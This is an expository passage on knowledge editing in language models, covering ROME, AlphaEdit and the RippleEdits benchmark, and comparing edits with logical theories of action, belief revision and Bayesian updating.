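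Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because these models' layers have a different structure. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models produced incoherent text, though a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after 2,000 sequential edits. Making 10,000 edits in one batch still worked, so repeated editing seems to cause much of the damage, rather than the number of facts edited. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the collapse to repeated edits gradually disrupting the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Their method preserves these directions and kept general abilities largely intact in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

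Other new methods also do well in their own tests. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes vectors that represent short sequences of words, and retains over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. But success with short facts may not carry over to longer texts. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduces MOSE, which preserved general abilities during CounterFact edits. When *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on longer passages, accuracy on three language tasks fell to nearly zero within 500 edits, while scores stayed close to their original values with ManiEdit's own method.

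### An action law without a second step

A ROME update resembles one of Thielscher's action laws, though editing researchers do not make the comparison. Both replace an old value with a new one and specify only the direct effect.

An action law leaves every other fluent unchanged, whereas ROME leaves another key's value exactly unchanged only when the fraction above is zero. ROME minimises the total squared error over the existing key-value pairs. This is a form of minimal change, but it is measured by distances between vectors rather than the number of facts changed, so the model could give a wrong answer about the Louvre even when the total error is small.

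After applying the action law, Thielscher's method applies causal relationships, which add the fact that the lamp is on. ROME has no such second step and no constraint to check. Some consequences follow anyway, probably because later layers use the new value as input. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. The later layers presumably processed the island's hidden state much like that of a Scottish place.

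Facts that the model retrieves through another subject's key cannot change in this way. Meng and colleagues note that ROME needs separate edits to change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". MEMIT has the same limitation. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may therefore still name it as the most famous landmark in Paris.

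AlphaEdit could make that error harder to remove. If the key for Paris is in the protected set, the projection preserves the value that key retrieves, including any information about the tower. The method protects a key whether or not the facts it retrieves should change, just as applying inertia to every fluent would keep Thielscher's lamp off.

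## RippleEdits: testing what follows from an edited fact

The usual tests of ROME and AlphaEdit do not check whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of edits and questions, to compare editing methods on this. They released it in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. The full ripple effect of an edit can be very large, so the questions cover only facts within two links of the edit's subject or object in a network of triples.

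### Six criteria

Cohen and colleagues explain their criteria with an invented edit that gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling after the edit. The answers below follow *PropMEND*'s worked version of the example, which lists Carminowe as a Member of Parliament.

| Criterion | What it tests | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
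| Logical generalization | facts that follow by a rule, here that siblings are siblings of each other | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | chains that continue from the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of Parliament |
| Compositionality II | chains that lead to the edited subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
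| Subject aliasing | other names for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | other objects of the same relation | Who are Prince's siblings, apart from Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | other relations of the same subject | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw |

Preservation (labeled "forgetfulness" in the released data) and relation specificity test what should stay the same, and the other four criteria test what should change. Relation specificity is a harder test of locality than CounterFact's, which covers only other subjects. With ROME, a question about Prince's mother retrieves much the same value as a question about his siblings.

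When a question has several correct answers, the benchmark accepts any of them. In PropMEND's version of the example, Tyka Nelson is also a correct answer to the questions about Paisley Park Records and Prince Roger Nelson. A model could therefore answer both questions correctly even if the edit had not changed its answers.

### From Wikidata to test questions

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and fall into three groups. Recent facts were added or changed in the 250 days after July 2022, so a model trained earlier would probably not know them. Random facts cover subjects ranging from obscure to well known. Popular facts are about subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

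RippleEdits uses recent facts as edits unchanged. For random and popular facts, a program replaces the object with one of the same type from another triple with the same relation. One such edit makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the spouse of Bill Gates. The program then combines each edit with other triples about the people or things involved. For compositionality I, it takes each fact about the new object and creates a query that reaches it through the subject, such as one for the profession of Prince's sibling. For compositionality II, it looks for triples in which the edited subject is the object, such as the one linking Paisley Park Records to its founder, Prince.

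Handwritten templates turn the results into unfinished sentences for the model to complete, such as "The date of birth of Prince is". Because people had to write the templates and rules, the benchmark uses only 54 relations. Each edit has 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the group.

The number of edits in RippleEdits is unclear. The abstract gives 5,000, but the paper's table lists 2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 popular edits, or 4,000 in all. PropMEND's training, validation and test sets add up to 4,686. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports 885 popular edits, while *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 839 as the full number. Scores from different papers may therefore not be based on the same edits.

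Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found all of them sound, meaning that the subject, relation and object were of compatible types. A question about the capital of Hillary Clinton, for example, would fail. They did not check whether the expected answer follows from the edit.

### A list of dependent relations

For each relation r, Cohen and colleagues wrote a list, D_r, of the relations that depend on it, to decide which facts should change. The list for "mother" includes sibling, sister, brother, aunt and uncle. Each relation on a list has a rule for working out the new answer. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, her children become that person's siblings. The program generates logical generalization questions about relations on the list and relation specificity questions about relations that are not on it.

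These lists serve much the same purpose as Thielscher's influence relation, though Cohen and colleagues do not make the comparison. In both cases, a person specifies a direction that a constraint lacks. Thielscher's method takes less manual work, because RippleEdits needs a separate handwritten rule for every relation in D_r.

Thielscher's program uses the influence relation to compute the new state, whereas an editing method never receives D_r, which only determines the questions and their expected answers. To answer correctly, the model must have learned the same dependencies in training, and the edit must use them.

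Mistakes in the lists affect the scores. If the list for "mother" had left out "aunt", a model that correctly updated a person's aunts after an edit to the mother would score lower on relation specificity.

### Prince's mother

Two passages in the published paper contradict each other about Prince's mother. The definition of relation specificity gives her as its example of a fact that should not change when Prince gains a sibling. But the description of the pipeline includes a rule that a person has the same mother as their sibling. Under this rule, an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling should also make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. The rule also places "mother" on the list for "sibling", so the program would not write a relation specificity question about Prince's mother after this edit. At least one of the passages must misdescribe how the benchmark treats sibling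 edits.

Each passage makes sense in some circumstances. If a model has no information about a man's mother, learning that he is Prince's brother is good evidence that she is Mattie Shaw. But if the model already has someone else as his mother, the new fact conflicts with the old ones.

The constraint that siblings have the same mother doesn't determine how to resolve the conflict. After the edit, Prince and Carminowe are siblings with different mothers, and changing either man's mother would satisfy the constraint for the two of them. Counting the changes doesn't favor either repair, because either would give two people a new mother. Each man has one other sibling in PropMEND's version of the example (Tyka Nelson and John Carminowe). The lamp circuit had the same problem, since lighting the lamp and opening switch 2 were equally small repairs. The men could also be half-brothers with the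 same father, in which case neither mother changes and the constraint has an exception.

Thielscher's method would need an influence pair to choose between the repairs. The natural pair leads from mother to sibling, because having the same mother makes people siblings and not the other way round. With only that pair, no causal relationship applies after the edit, so there is no successor state. The edit would be impossible on its own, like enticing a dead turkey to walk. To make it possible, the editor would have to specify an event that explains it, such as an adoption.

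Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, describe the same ambiguity for fathers. If an edit makes A and B siblings, A's father could become B's father, as if he had adopted B, or B's father could become A's, as if he had adopted A. The two outcomes cannot both be true. Their system can store a rule for each and let the user choose. They cite *EVEDIT* for the point that the usual form of an edit gives no way to decide between them.

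### The first results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2023. They scored an edit only if the edited model gave the new fact correctly. They also left out questions that relied on facts the model could not give correctly before the edit. If an edit changes someone's mother, for instance, the model can name the person's new siblings only if it can already name the new mother's children.

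This filter prevents gaps in a model's knowledge from counting as failures of the edit, but it also means each combination of model and method is tested on a different set of questions. For GPT-J, 34% of the questions about random facts remained, compared with 76% of those about popular facts.

As a baseline, the researchers used in-context editing, which adds the new fact to the prompt in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

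| Criterion | ROME, GPT-J, random | ROME, GPT-J, popular | ROME, LLaMA 7B, popular | In-context, LLaMA 7B, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 53.8 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 40.8 | 44.1 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 49.9 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.8 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 15.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 39.4 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
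| Average | 48.8 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 81.3 |

Cohen and colleagues report average accuracies of 38% to 66% for weight editing, although their tables include one average of 71.4%, for ROME on recent facts in GPT-NeoX. The averages count all six criteria equally, which overstates how well weight editing handled consequences. For popular facts in LLaMA, ROME scored 100% on both subject aliasing and preservation but averaged about 24% on the other four criteria, compared with 72% for in-context editing.

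In-context editing had a higher average than ROME in five of the six direct comparisons. The exception was recent facts in GPT-NeoX, where it scored 69.9%. Its main weakness was logical generalization, where even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 31.0% on popular facts. When the researchers examined 100 of GPT-3's responses to logical generalization questions, it had declined to answer in 49. LLaMA had declined in 28.

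With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts and only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that editing a well-known entity is more severe because more facts depend on that entity. The filter may also have contributed to the gap, since it removed about two thirds of the questions about random facts but only a quarter of those about popular facts. The two scores therefore come from differently selected questions.

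Relation specificity scores show how much an edit damages the model's other knowledge of the same subject. The filter keeps only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. ROME's score of 20.6% for popular facts in LLaMA therefore means that after one fact about a well-known subject was changed, the model got about four fifths of the other facts tested about that subject wrong. ROME looked much less damaging on CounterFact, partly because CounterFact asks about other subjects and only checks which of two objects the model rates as more likely.

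No weight-editing method was best on every criterion. On GPT-2, averaged over the three groups, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% to 26.5%) but lower on compositionality I (17.0% to 37.9%).

### What the wrong answers were

To see how edits failed, Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers for each pairing of an editing method (ROME or in-context editing) with a model (GPT-2, GPT-NeoX or LLaMA). The model gave the old answer in only 10% to 32% of these cases, depending on the pairing. In the rest, it declined to answer, with a word such as "unknown", or produced another wrong object or unrelated text. For ROME on LLaMA, 20.5% were old answers, 45% were refusals and 34.5% were other wrong objects or unrelated text.

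A model that still places Messi in the French league is therefore a clear example of a failed edit, but not the most common kind in this sample. Excessive inertia, in the logical sense, would explain only the old answers. A different wrong object suggests that the edit disturbed the fact without producing the right replacement.

These percentages probably understate how often old answers persist when they should change. The sample appears to include questions on preservation and relation specificity, where the old answer is correct and so never counts as an error. Without those questions, old answers would make up a larger share of the failures.

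### Newer methods on the same benchmark

In 2025, Park and colleagues tested their method, SUIT, along with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on 100 popular edits, making and scoring each edit separately. The table gives their results as percentages. The last column instead comes from PropMEND and gives the share of questions in its test set for which a correct answer already appears in the text of the edit.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT | Answer appears in the edit |
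|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 55.2 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 11.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100 | 100 | 81.9 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 | 3.2 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT preserved other facts about the subject much better than MEMIT did, but were only slightly better at logical generalization. This fits their design, since both limit what else an edit changes and neither adds a way to infer the edit's consequences.

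The zeros for compositionality II are surprising, because Cohen and colleagues found scores between 5% and 42% for weight editing on popular facts. One possible reason is that few questions remained, since not every edit in the benchmark has questions of both compositional kinds and the filter removes more. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which also used 100 popular edits, between 18 and 99 edits passed the filter, depending on the model and method. The paper warns against comparing such scores directly.

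MEMIT's score for subject aliasing depends heavily on the set-up. It was 13.1% in Park and colleagues' test, 75.7% in Dong and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, and 100% in Cohen and colleagues' test of popular facts in GPT-J.

Two papers from 2026 report better results for new methods. In a test of all the popular edits on Llama 3 8B, *MetaKE* scored higher than AlphaEdit on five criteria and matched it on subject aliasing. Huang and colleagues report 72.1% on logical generalization for their method on the same model, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit and 61.6% for SUIT. These figures are not comparable with Park and colleagues' because, in Huang and colleagues' test, every method also edits related facts that a program has worked out beforehand. A high score therefore shows that a method can store a list of consequences, which is easier than deriving them from a single edit.

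Huang and colleagues also found that, on average, five editing methods changed 62.5% of the facts in GPT-J that should have changed and damaged 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit changed more of the first group than ROME did (66.8% against 60.5%) but also damaged more of the second (71.2% against 65.9%).

Supplying the new fact in the prompt still worked better than editing the weights in an August 2026 comparison. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* tested retrieval-augmented generation, which stores the edits outside the model, searches them for each question and adds the edits it retrieves to the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation scored 43.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 16.8% for AlphaEdit and 14.5% for ROME.

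### Missing facts and copied answers

A language model may also differ from Wikidata on facts that an edit does not change. Suppose an edit makes someone a graduate of a certain university, and the question is which city they studied in. A model that places the university in the wrong city will answer incorrectly even if it has fully learned the edited fact.

Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters, using an improved version of MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. When they removed questions that relied on facts the model did not have, its score for logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%, so missing facts explain little of the low score. When they kept all the questions and put the linking fact in the prompt, the score rose to 33.1%, and the combined score for the two kinds of compositionality rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. Some of this improvement may be due to copying, since the added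 fact can contain the answer. For the question about the professions of Prince's siblings, for instance, the linking fact is that Nicholas Carminowe is a Member of Parliament.

The edit can also contain the answer. In PropMEND's test set, the correct answer to 31.9% of the questions appears word for word in the edit. A model could get many of these right by repeating the name it has just learned, without working anything out.

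To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each new fact and scored the two kinds of question separately. On questions that test whether an edit spreads, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% when the edit contained the answer and fell from 9.2% to 7.8% when it did not. Adding the fact to the prompt instead raised the two scores to 36.7% and 22.4%. The researchers did not use Cohen and colleagues' filter because they wanted every method to answer the same questions. The test therefore includes obscure people and places that such a small model knows little about, which lowers all the scores.

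A question can be hard even when the edit contains its answer. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT all scored zero on compositionality II questions in Park and colleagues' test, although the answer to every such question is in the edit. To name Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, for example, a model has to identify the founder as Prince and then retrieve the new fact about him.

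### Facts far from the edit

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers a small fraction of the possible ripple effects. It has no questions about consequences more than two links away, and it does not check that distant facts stay the same, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France. There are too many such facts to check them all. Cohen and colleagues write that it is unclear how a program could determine which of them an edit should affect, a difficulty that Dennett's second robot also faced.

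## A changed university: an edited model against an ideal believer

RippleEdits takes its expected answers from rules that people wrote for each relation, and those rules can conflict, as they do for Prince's mother. A more general standard is what an ideal believer, with perfect logic and unlimited time, would conclude from the edit. The two main theories of such a believer differ in whether each sentence is simply believed or not, or is given a probability. Hase and colleagues used the probabilistic theory to build a test in which a program can calculate the right answer for every edit.

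### Giving up as little as possible

AGM theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a believer as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this an unrealistic but useful idealisation. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

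The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent. The usual definition builds revision from the other two: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. One first gives up "not p" and then adds p. If nothing in K contradicts p, the first step removes nothing.

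Contraction should remove as little as possible, but several removals are often equally small. Almeida and Casals give the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learns that it is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three original beliefs would restore consistency. AGM theory leaves the choice to a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, which places the beliefs that explain most, such as laws of nature, above single facts. All three beliefs are single facts, so this rule does not help her choose among them.

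### Correcting a belief and recording a change

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that the AGM rules suit only new information about an unchanged world. They kept the name revision for that case and used update for bringing beliefs into line with a world that has changed. Their examples of update include raising an employee's salary by 5% and recording the effects of a robot's actions, for which they cite Ginsberg and Smith's possible worlds approach and Winslett's work. The ramification problem is therefore a problem about update, whereas editing researchers who appeal to AGM are borrowing a theory of revision. (Neither literature draws this contrast between the two fields.)

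The same edit request can have different consequences under the two readings. Suppose a model has learned that two sisters, Ana and Eva, study at the same university, but not whether that university is Lyon or Turin. The request is (Ana, studies at, Turin).

| Possible world before the edit | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| both at Lyon | ruled out | Ana at Turin, Eva at Lyon |
| both at Turin | both at Turin | both at Turin |
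| What to believe about Eva | she is at Turin | she is at Lyon or Turin |

We also learn where Eva is if the request describes where Ana has been all along, but we learn nothing about Eva if it describes a move Ana has just made to Turin. Update applies the change to each possible world separately, while revision selects from the possible worlds as a group.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, describes two rooms whose lights are either both on or both off. A photograph showing that the light is on in room B implies that the light in room A is on too (revision), while watching a robot enter room B and trigger its motion sensor implies nothing about room A (update). Bonanno shows that the formal rules for revision and update are nearly the same, and his models of the two scenarios differ only in which state counts as closest when the light in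 B is on. A program could use the same machinery for both if somebody told it which kind of change had occurred, but a bare triple doesn't include that information. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026), which concerns documents rather than model weights, tests the two separately. Its revision task is to correct English Wikipedia from editions in other languages, and its update task is to bring reports up to date as their sources change.

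Confusing the two can produce a result much like the switch that jumps open in Thielscher's circuit. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through Katsuno and Mendelzon's best-known example, in which either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. A robot then makes sure that the book is on the floor. Under any AGM revision, it follows that the magazine is on the table, as if moving the book could have put it there. Aravanis proves that some methods that satisfy Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update give the same result. He adds a rule that a change must not affect the parts of a world that are irrelevant to it. He argues that a version of this rule that includes causes at least partly solves the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

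### Many possible worlds

Even when an edit is clearly a correction, many states of the world may fit it, as with the edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 that we judge such suppositions by the possible worlds most similar to our own. A world where both men are French differs from ours in two nationalities, so it is presumably less similar than one where only Obama's or only Trudeau's has changed. But similarity gives no obvious reason to choose between those last two. Hase and colleagues point out the same difficulty with simple denials. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live in many other places, and there is little reason to pick any of them.

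*EVEDIT* settles such cases with its deduction anchor, the facts that must stay true. Whatever follows from the anchor and the edit together should be true afterwards, and the editor deletes any old fact that conflicts with it. The compatriots show why the choice of anchor matters, if we assume that nobody has two nationalities:

| Anchor | What follows from the anchor and the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
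| no facts | nothing about either man's own nationality | both old nationalities stay and contradict the edit |
| every fact that the edit does not refute by itself | both old nationalities, and that the men are compatriots | a contradiction, from which anything follows |
| Trudeau is Canadian | Obama is Canadian | "Obama is American" goes |

According to *EVEDIT*, most earlier work implicitly assumed an empty anchor, and Cohen and colleagues implicitly assumed the largest one. *EVEDIT* predicts that a model given such an edit will become less certain about related facts. It tested this with prompts stating that one city was near another in a different country, then asking which country the first city was in. The models' confidence in their most likely answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that reasoned better.

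The remedy is to replace the triple with a description of an event. For instance, a report that Obama had taken Canadian citizenship would mark the edit as an update and imply that Trudeau's nationality was unchanged. The researchers had GPT-3.5 discard edits from CounterFact that could not happen as future events and write a description for each of the others. Llama 2 7B answered related questions with more certainty when prompted with these descriptions than with the bare fact. More certainty is an improvement only where the description settles the question, so for each edit the benchmark includes one question whose correct answer is "I don't know".

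### What else an edit request leaves out

The compatriots illustrate one of twelve problems that Hase and colleagues raise about editing. Several others also concern what the right result would be. The correct response to evidence depends on what one already believes, as the raven paradox shows. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple should count in its favour. How much it counts depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. If every raven so far has been black, the apple proves the claim when it is the last object, but adds almost nothing when billions remain. Two rational believers can thus draw different conclusions from the same fact. Hase and colleagues know of no editing study that checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions.

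An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or supporting evidence. This matters because developers want models to accept their corrections but doubt false claims from users, and the usual tests do not distinguish the two. Developers might also want to check that they can change even a model's most basic beliefs, but nobody knows what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, including what the Apollo astronauts would have brought back. The consequences of ordinary facts can be hard to label too. If biologists establish that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

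The time and computation needed to make beliefs coherent are a separate problem. An agent that spent all its time on this would never act, which is Hamlet's problem again. People usually stop once their conclusions are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Hase and colleagues found no work that gave competing editing methods the same amount of computation. This made little difference at the time, since most methods needed no more than 20 to 40 gradient steps, but a method that traced consequences through a model's knowledge could need far more.

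### An invented world and its ideal believer

To avoid these uncertainties, Hase and colleagues built a world in which they knew how every fact depended on others. They took people, places and ten relations from Wikidata and arranged these relations in five pairs, where one relation in each pair affects the other. For example, a person's place of education affects their occupation, place of birth affects citizenship, and position affects sports team. A program then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts. The sentences are noisy, so the text may give the same person different universities, but the true one appears most often. Other sentences state that a claim is true or false, or join claims with "and", "or" and "not".

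The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on this text until it had memorised over 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, to serve as the ideal believer. It counts how often each object appears with a given subject and relation, adds one to every count so that nothing starts at zero, and divides by the total. To find the probability of an occupation, it considers each university the person might have attended:

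p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | university) × p(university)

The Σ adds up the results for all the universities. An edit counts as extra sightings of the new fact, and the researchers used the fewest that raised its probability to at least 95%.

Suppose the world has two universities, North and South, and two occupations, producer and politician. The text places Ada at North eight times and at South twice. Adding one to each count gives a probability of 9/12, or 75%, for North and 3/12, or 25%, for South. Suppose also that 20% of people from North are politicians, compared with 90% from South. The probability that Ada is a politician is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 37.5%, so she is more likely to be a producer.

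Now an edit places her at South. Raising the probability of South to 95% takes 168 extra sightings, because (3 + 168) / (12 + 168) = 0.95. The probability that she is a politician becomes 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 86.5%, so her most likely occupation has changed even though nobody edited it.

This believer is ideal only for its own world. Its calculation ignores sentences about Ada's own occupation, which is correct here because the program that wrote the text chose each such sentence with probabilities that depended only on her university. In ordinary life, someone who had read ten reports that Ada was a producer would still believe them after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The calculation also runs only from university to occupation, so learning that Ada was a politician would not make South more probable, though most people would take it as some evidence that she studied there.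 The list of paired relations therefore serves much the same purpose as Thielscher's influence relation, though Hase and colleagues do not make this comparison. Finally, extra sightings are evidence about an unchanged world, so every edit in the test is a revision. The test does not cover changes in the world, such as a producer enrolling at South tomorrow and remaining a producer.

### Grace Stone Coates

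Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by applying rank-one LoRA to the second matrix of its feed-forward blocks, a method very similar to ROME. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. In the invented world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university a high probability but did not change her occupation. It also did not assign a high probability to "true" as the completion of a sentence that quoted the new fact and asked whether it was true.

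The researchers ran 5,000 such tests. The table shows the percentage of the transformer's answers that matched the Bayesian model's. The last two columns cover only edits that should change the answer to the dependent question.

| Question about | All edits, before | All edits, after | Answer should change, before | Answer should change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
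| a different relation of the same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| the same relation of another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| a different relation of another subject | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

The edit changed the right answer, so a model that simply repeated its old answers would score about as badly as the edited model, which fell from 97% to 1%. The fall is therefore not evidence that the edit erased what the model had learned about these people. Other results also suggest that edits leave most of this knowledge intact. When the researchers corrected facts that the transformer had failed to learn in training, accuracy on those facts rose from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on the same subjects' other facts fell only from 100% to 97%. This pattern resembles excessive inertia much more than the errors in RippleEdits did, where the old answer accounted for at most a third of the mistakes in any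 sample.

The probabilities show a similar pattern. In cases where the dependent answer should have changed, the edit raised the transformer's average error on that answer from 0.34 to 0.59, while lowering its error on the edited fact from 0.20 to 0.04. The initial error of 0.34 was already large, so the transformer matched the ideal believer poorly even before the edit.

The transformer was also poor at logic before any editing. For example, the probability it gave to "A and B" differed on average by 0.34 from the product of its probabilities for A and B, and editing did not change this. It had memorised the sentences with "and", "or" and "not" without learning what those words mean, so its failures on these questions are little evidence about the effects of editing.

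The same doubt applies to occupations. A transformer that has memorised every person's occupation separately can score 97% without having learned that universities affect occupations. If it never learned that dependence, no edit to the university could draw on it, and the failure would come from the training. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and that they tried only one kind of invented text and one kind of Bayesian model.

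### Larger models

Later tests on larger models mostly put the evidence in the prompt instead of editing the weights. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked models' updates against the models' own probabilities instead of an outside standard. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker says they prefer social observers. If the model assigns that remark three times the probability from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of Shakespeare, then adding the remark to the prompt should triple the model's odds for Austen.

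Across 6,460 such comparisons, larger models followed Bayes' theorem more closely. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was 0.906. But every model changed its odds too little. On a logarithmic scale, Llama 3.1 8B changed its odds by 0.46 units for every unit it should have, and the largest model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters, changed them by 0.48. The researchers could not fully explain this. All of these models are far smaller than today's best, and all were trained only to predict the next word.

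*DeltaLogic* (2026) also found that models changed their conclusions too little after a small alteration to the premises of a logic problem. Qwen3-1.7B solved 66.7% of the original problems but only 46.7% of the altered ones, and Qwen3-4B had just as strong a tendency to keep its old conclusions. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 40% by giving no definite answer to any altered problem. These figures come from only 30 problems. In the case of the candidate who loses priority, most models instead gave up conclusions they should have kept, so small models evidently make both mistakes, depending on the task.

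### Whether there are beliefs to edit

Comparing an edited language model with an ideal believer assumes that the model has beliefs. Some researchers think of a model as a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text, each with their own beliefs. An edit without context might then change what the model produces when it simulates one person but not another, which would explain some failures to generalise. Others treat a model as a database, which does not aim to be consistent, so whoever maintains it is responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues think that later training for truthful answers counts against both views to some extent, but nobody knows how much.

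If models do have beliefs, it is unclear what an edit should change to make a belief stronger or weaker. A model could express 80% confidence that an album is Beyoncé's latest by giving the title a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability of 100% to an answer that names the album and adds "I am 80% sure". An edit that raises the title's probability to 95% might not change the model's stated confidence.

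A few gradient steps may also have no connection with rational revision. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares edits with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to force a wrong output. Both are designed to produce a given output with as little change as possible, so an edit may succeed through a hidden shortcut that has nothing to do with meaning. After the edit to Coates's university, the model could complete the edited statement but did not treat it as true, which is compatible with such a shortcut.

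Training can still produce something close to Bayesian updating. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights and then see which one the user preferred, over five rounds. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises it after every choice. Gemma 2 9B trained on this assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, agreed with it 84% of the time. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model was close to chance. The researchers could read approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations. That model's own recommendations depended partly on those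 beliefs.

Hase and colleagues argued that ordinary training never requires a model to revise its beliefs. This experiment supports them, since the ability to revise beliefs appeared only after training that required it. But the beliefs in this experiment are about a user whose choices are in the prompt. A weight edit would need a similar procedure for facts learned in training, which the flight task does not provide.

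### The case against editing

*Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Pinter and Elhadad, 2023) concludes that developers should not rely on editing to keep models accurate. It argues this partly on the grounds that models were never reliable stores of facts. They are trained to continue text plausibly, so they repeat common errors and may answer the same question differently at different times. Some of the paper's evidence is now old, such as a 2019 test in which the best model completed only about 26.5% of facts correctly.

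Their argument from scale has held up better. They put the number of notable facts at over 100 million, based on a count of 107,323,022 items in Wikidata. An item is a person, place or thing that can have many facts attached to it, so the true number must be much higher. Recent methods have handled at most around 20,000 edits in sequence. Developers would have to choose which facts to correct, and would probably favour popular subjects. Edits could then damage obscure facts without any test detecting it. Some questions also have no correct object to insert. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the premise.

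Pinter and Elhadad also argue that ripple effects make consistent editing infeasible. Keeping beliefs consistent in a truth maintenance system can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is efficient in every case. However, this difficulty applies to any system that must keep a large body of facts consistent, wherever it stores them. Almeida and Casals report a comparable result for exact AGM revision. The difficulty is a good reason to expect approximate results from editing, but not to prefer another method.

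Pinter and Elhadad instead favour keeping facts in an outside store that the model searches, where changing a fact is as simple as updating a database. They concede that models sometimes ignore what they retrieve. In one test, GPT-3 often used outdated information from its weights even with newer text in the prompt. An outside store also does not derive consequences by itself, so if it contains separate entries for Messi's club and his league, someone has to change both.

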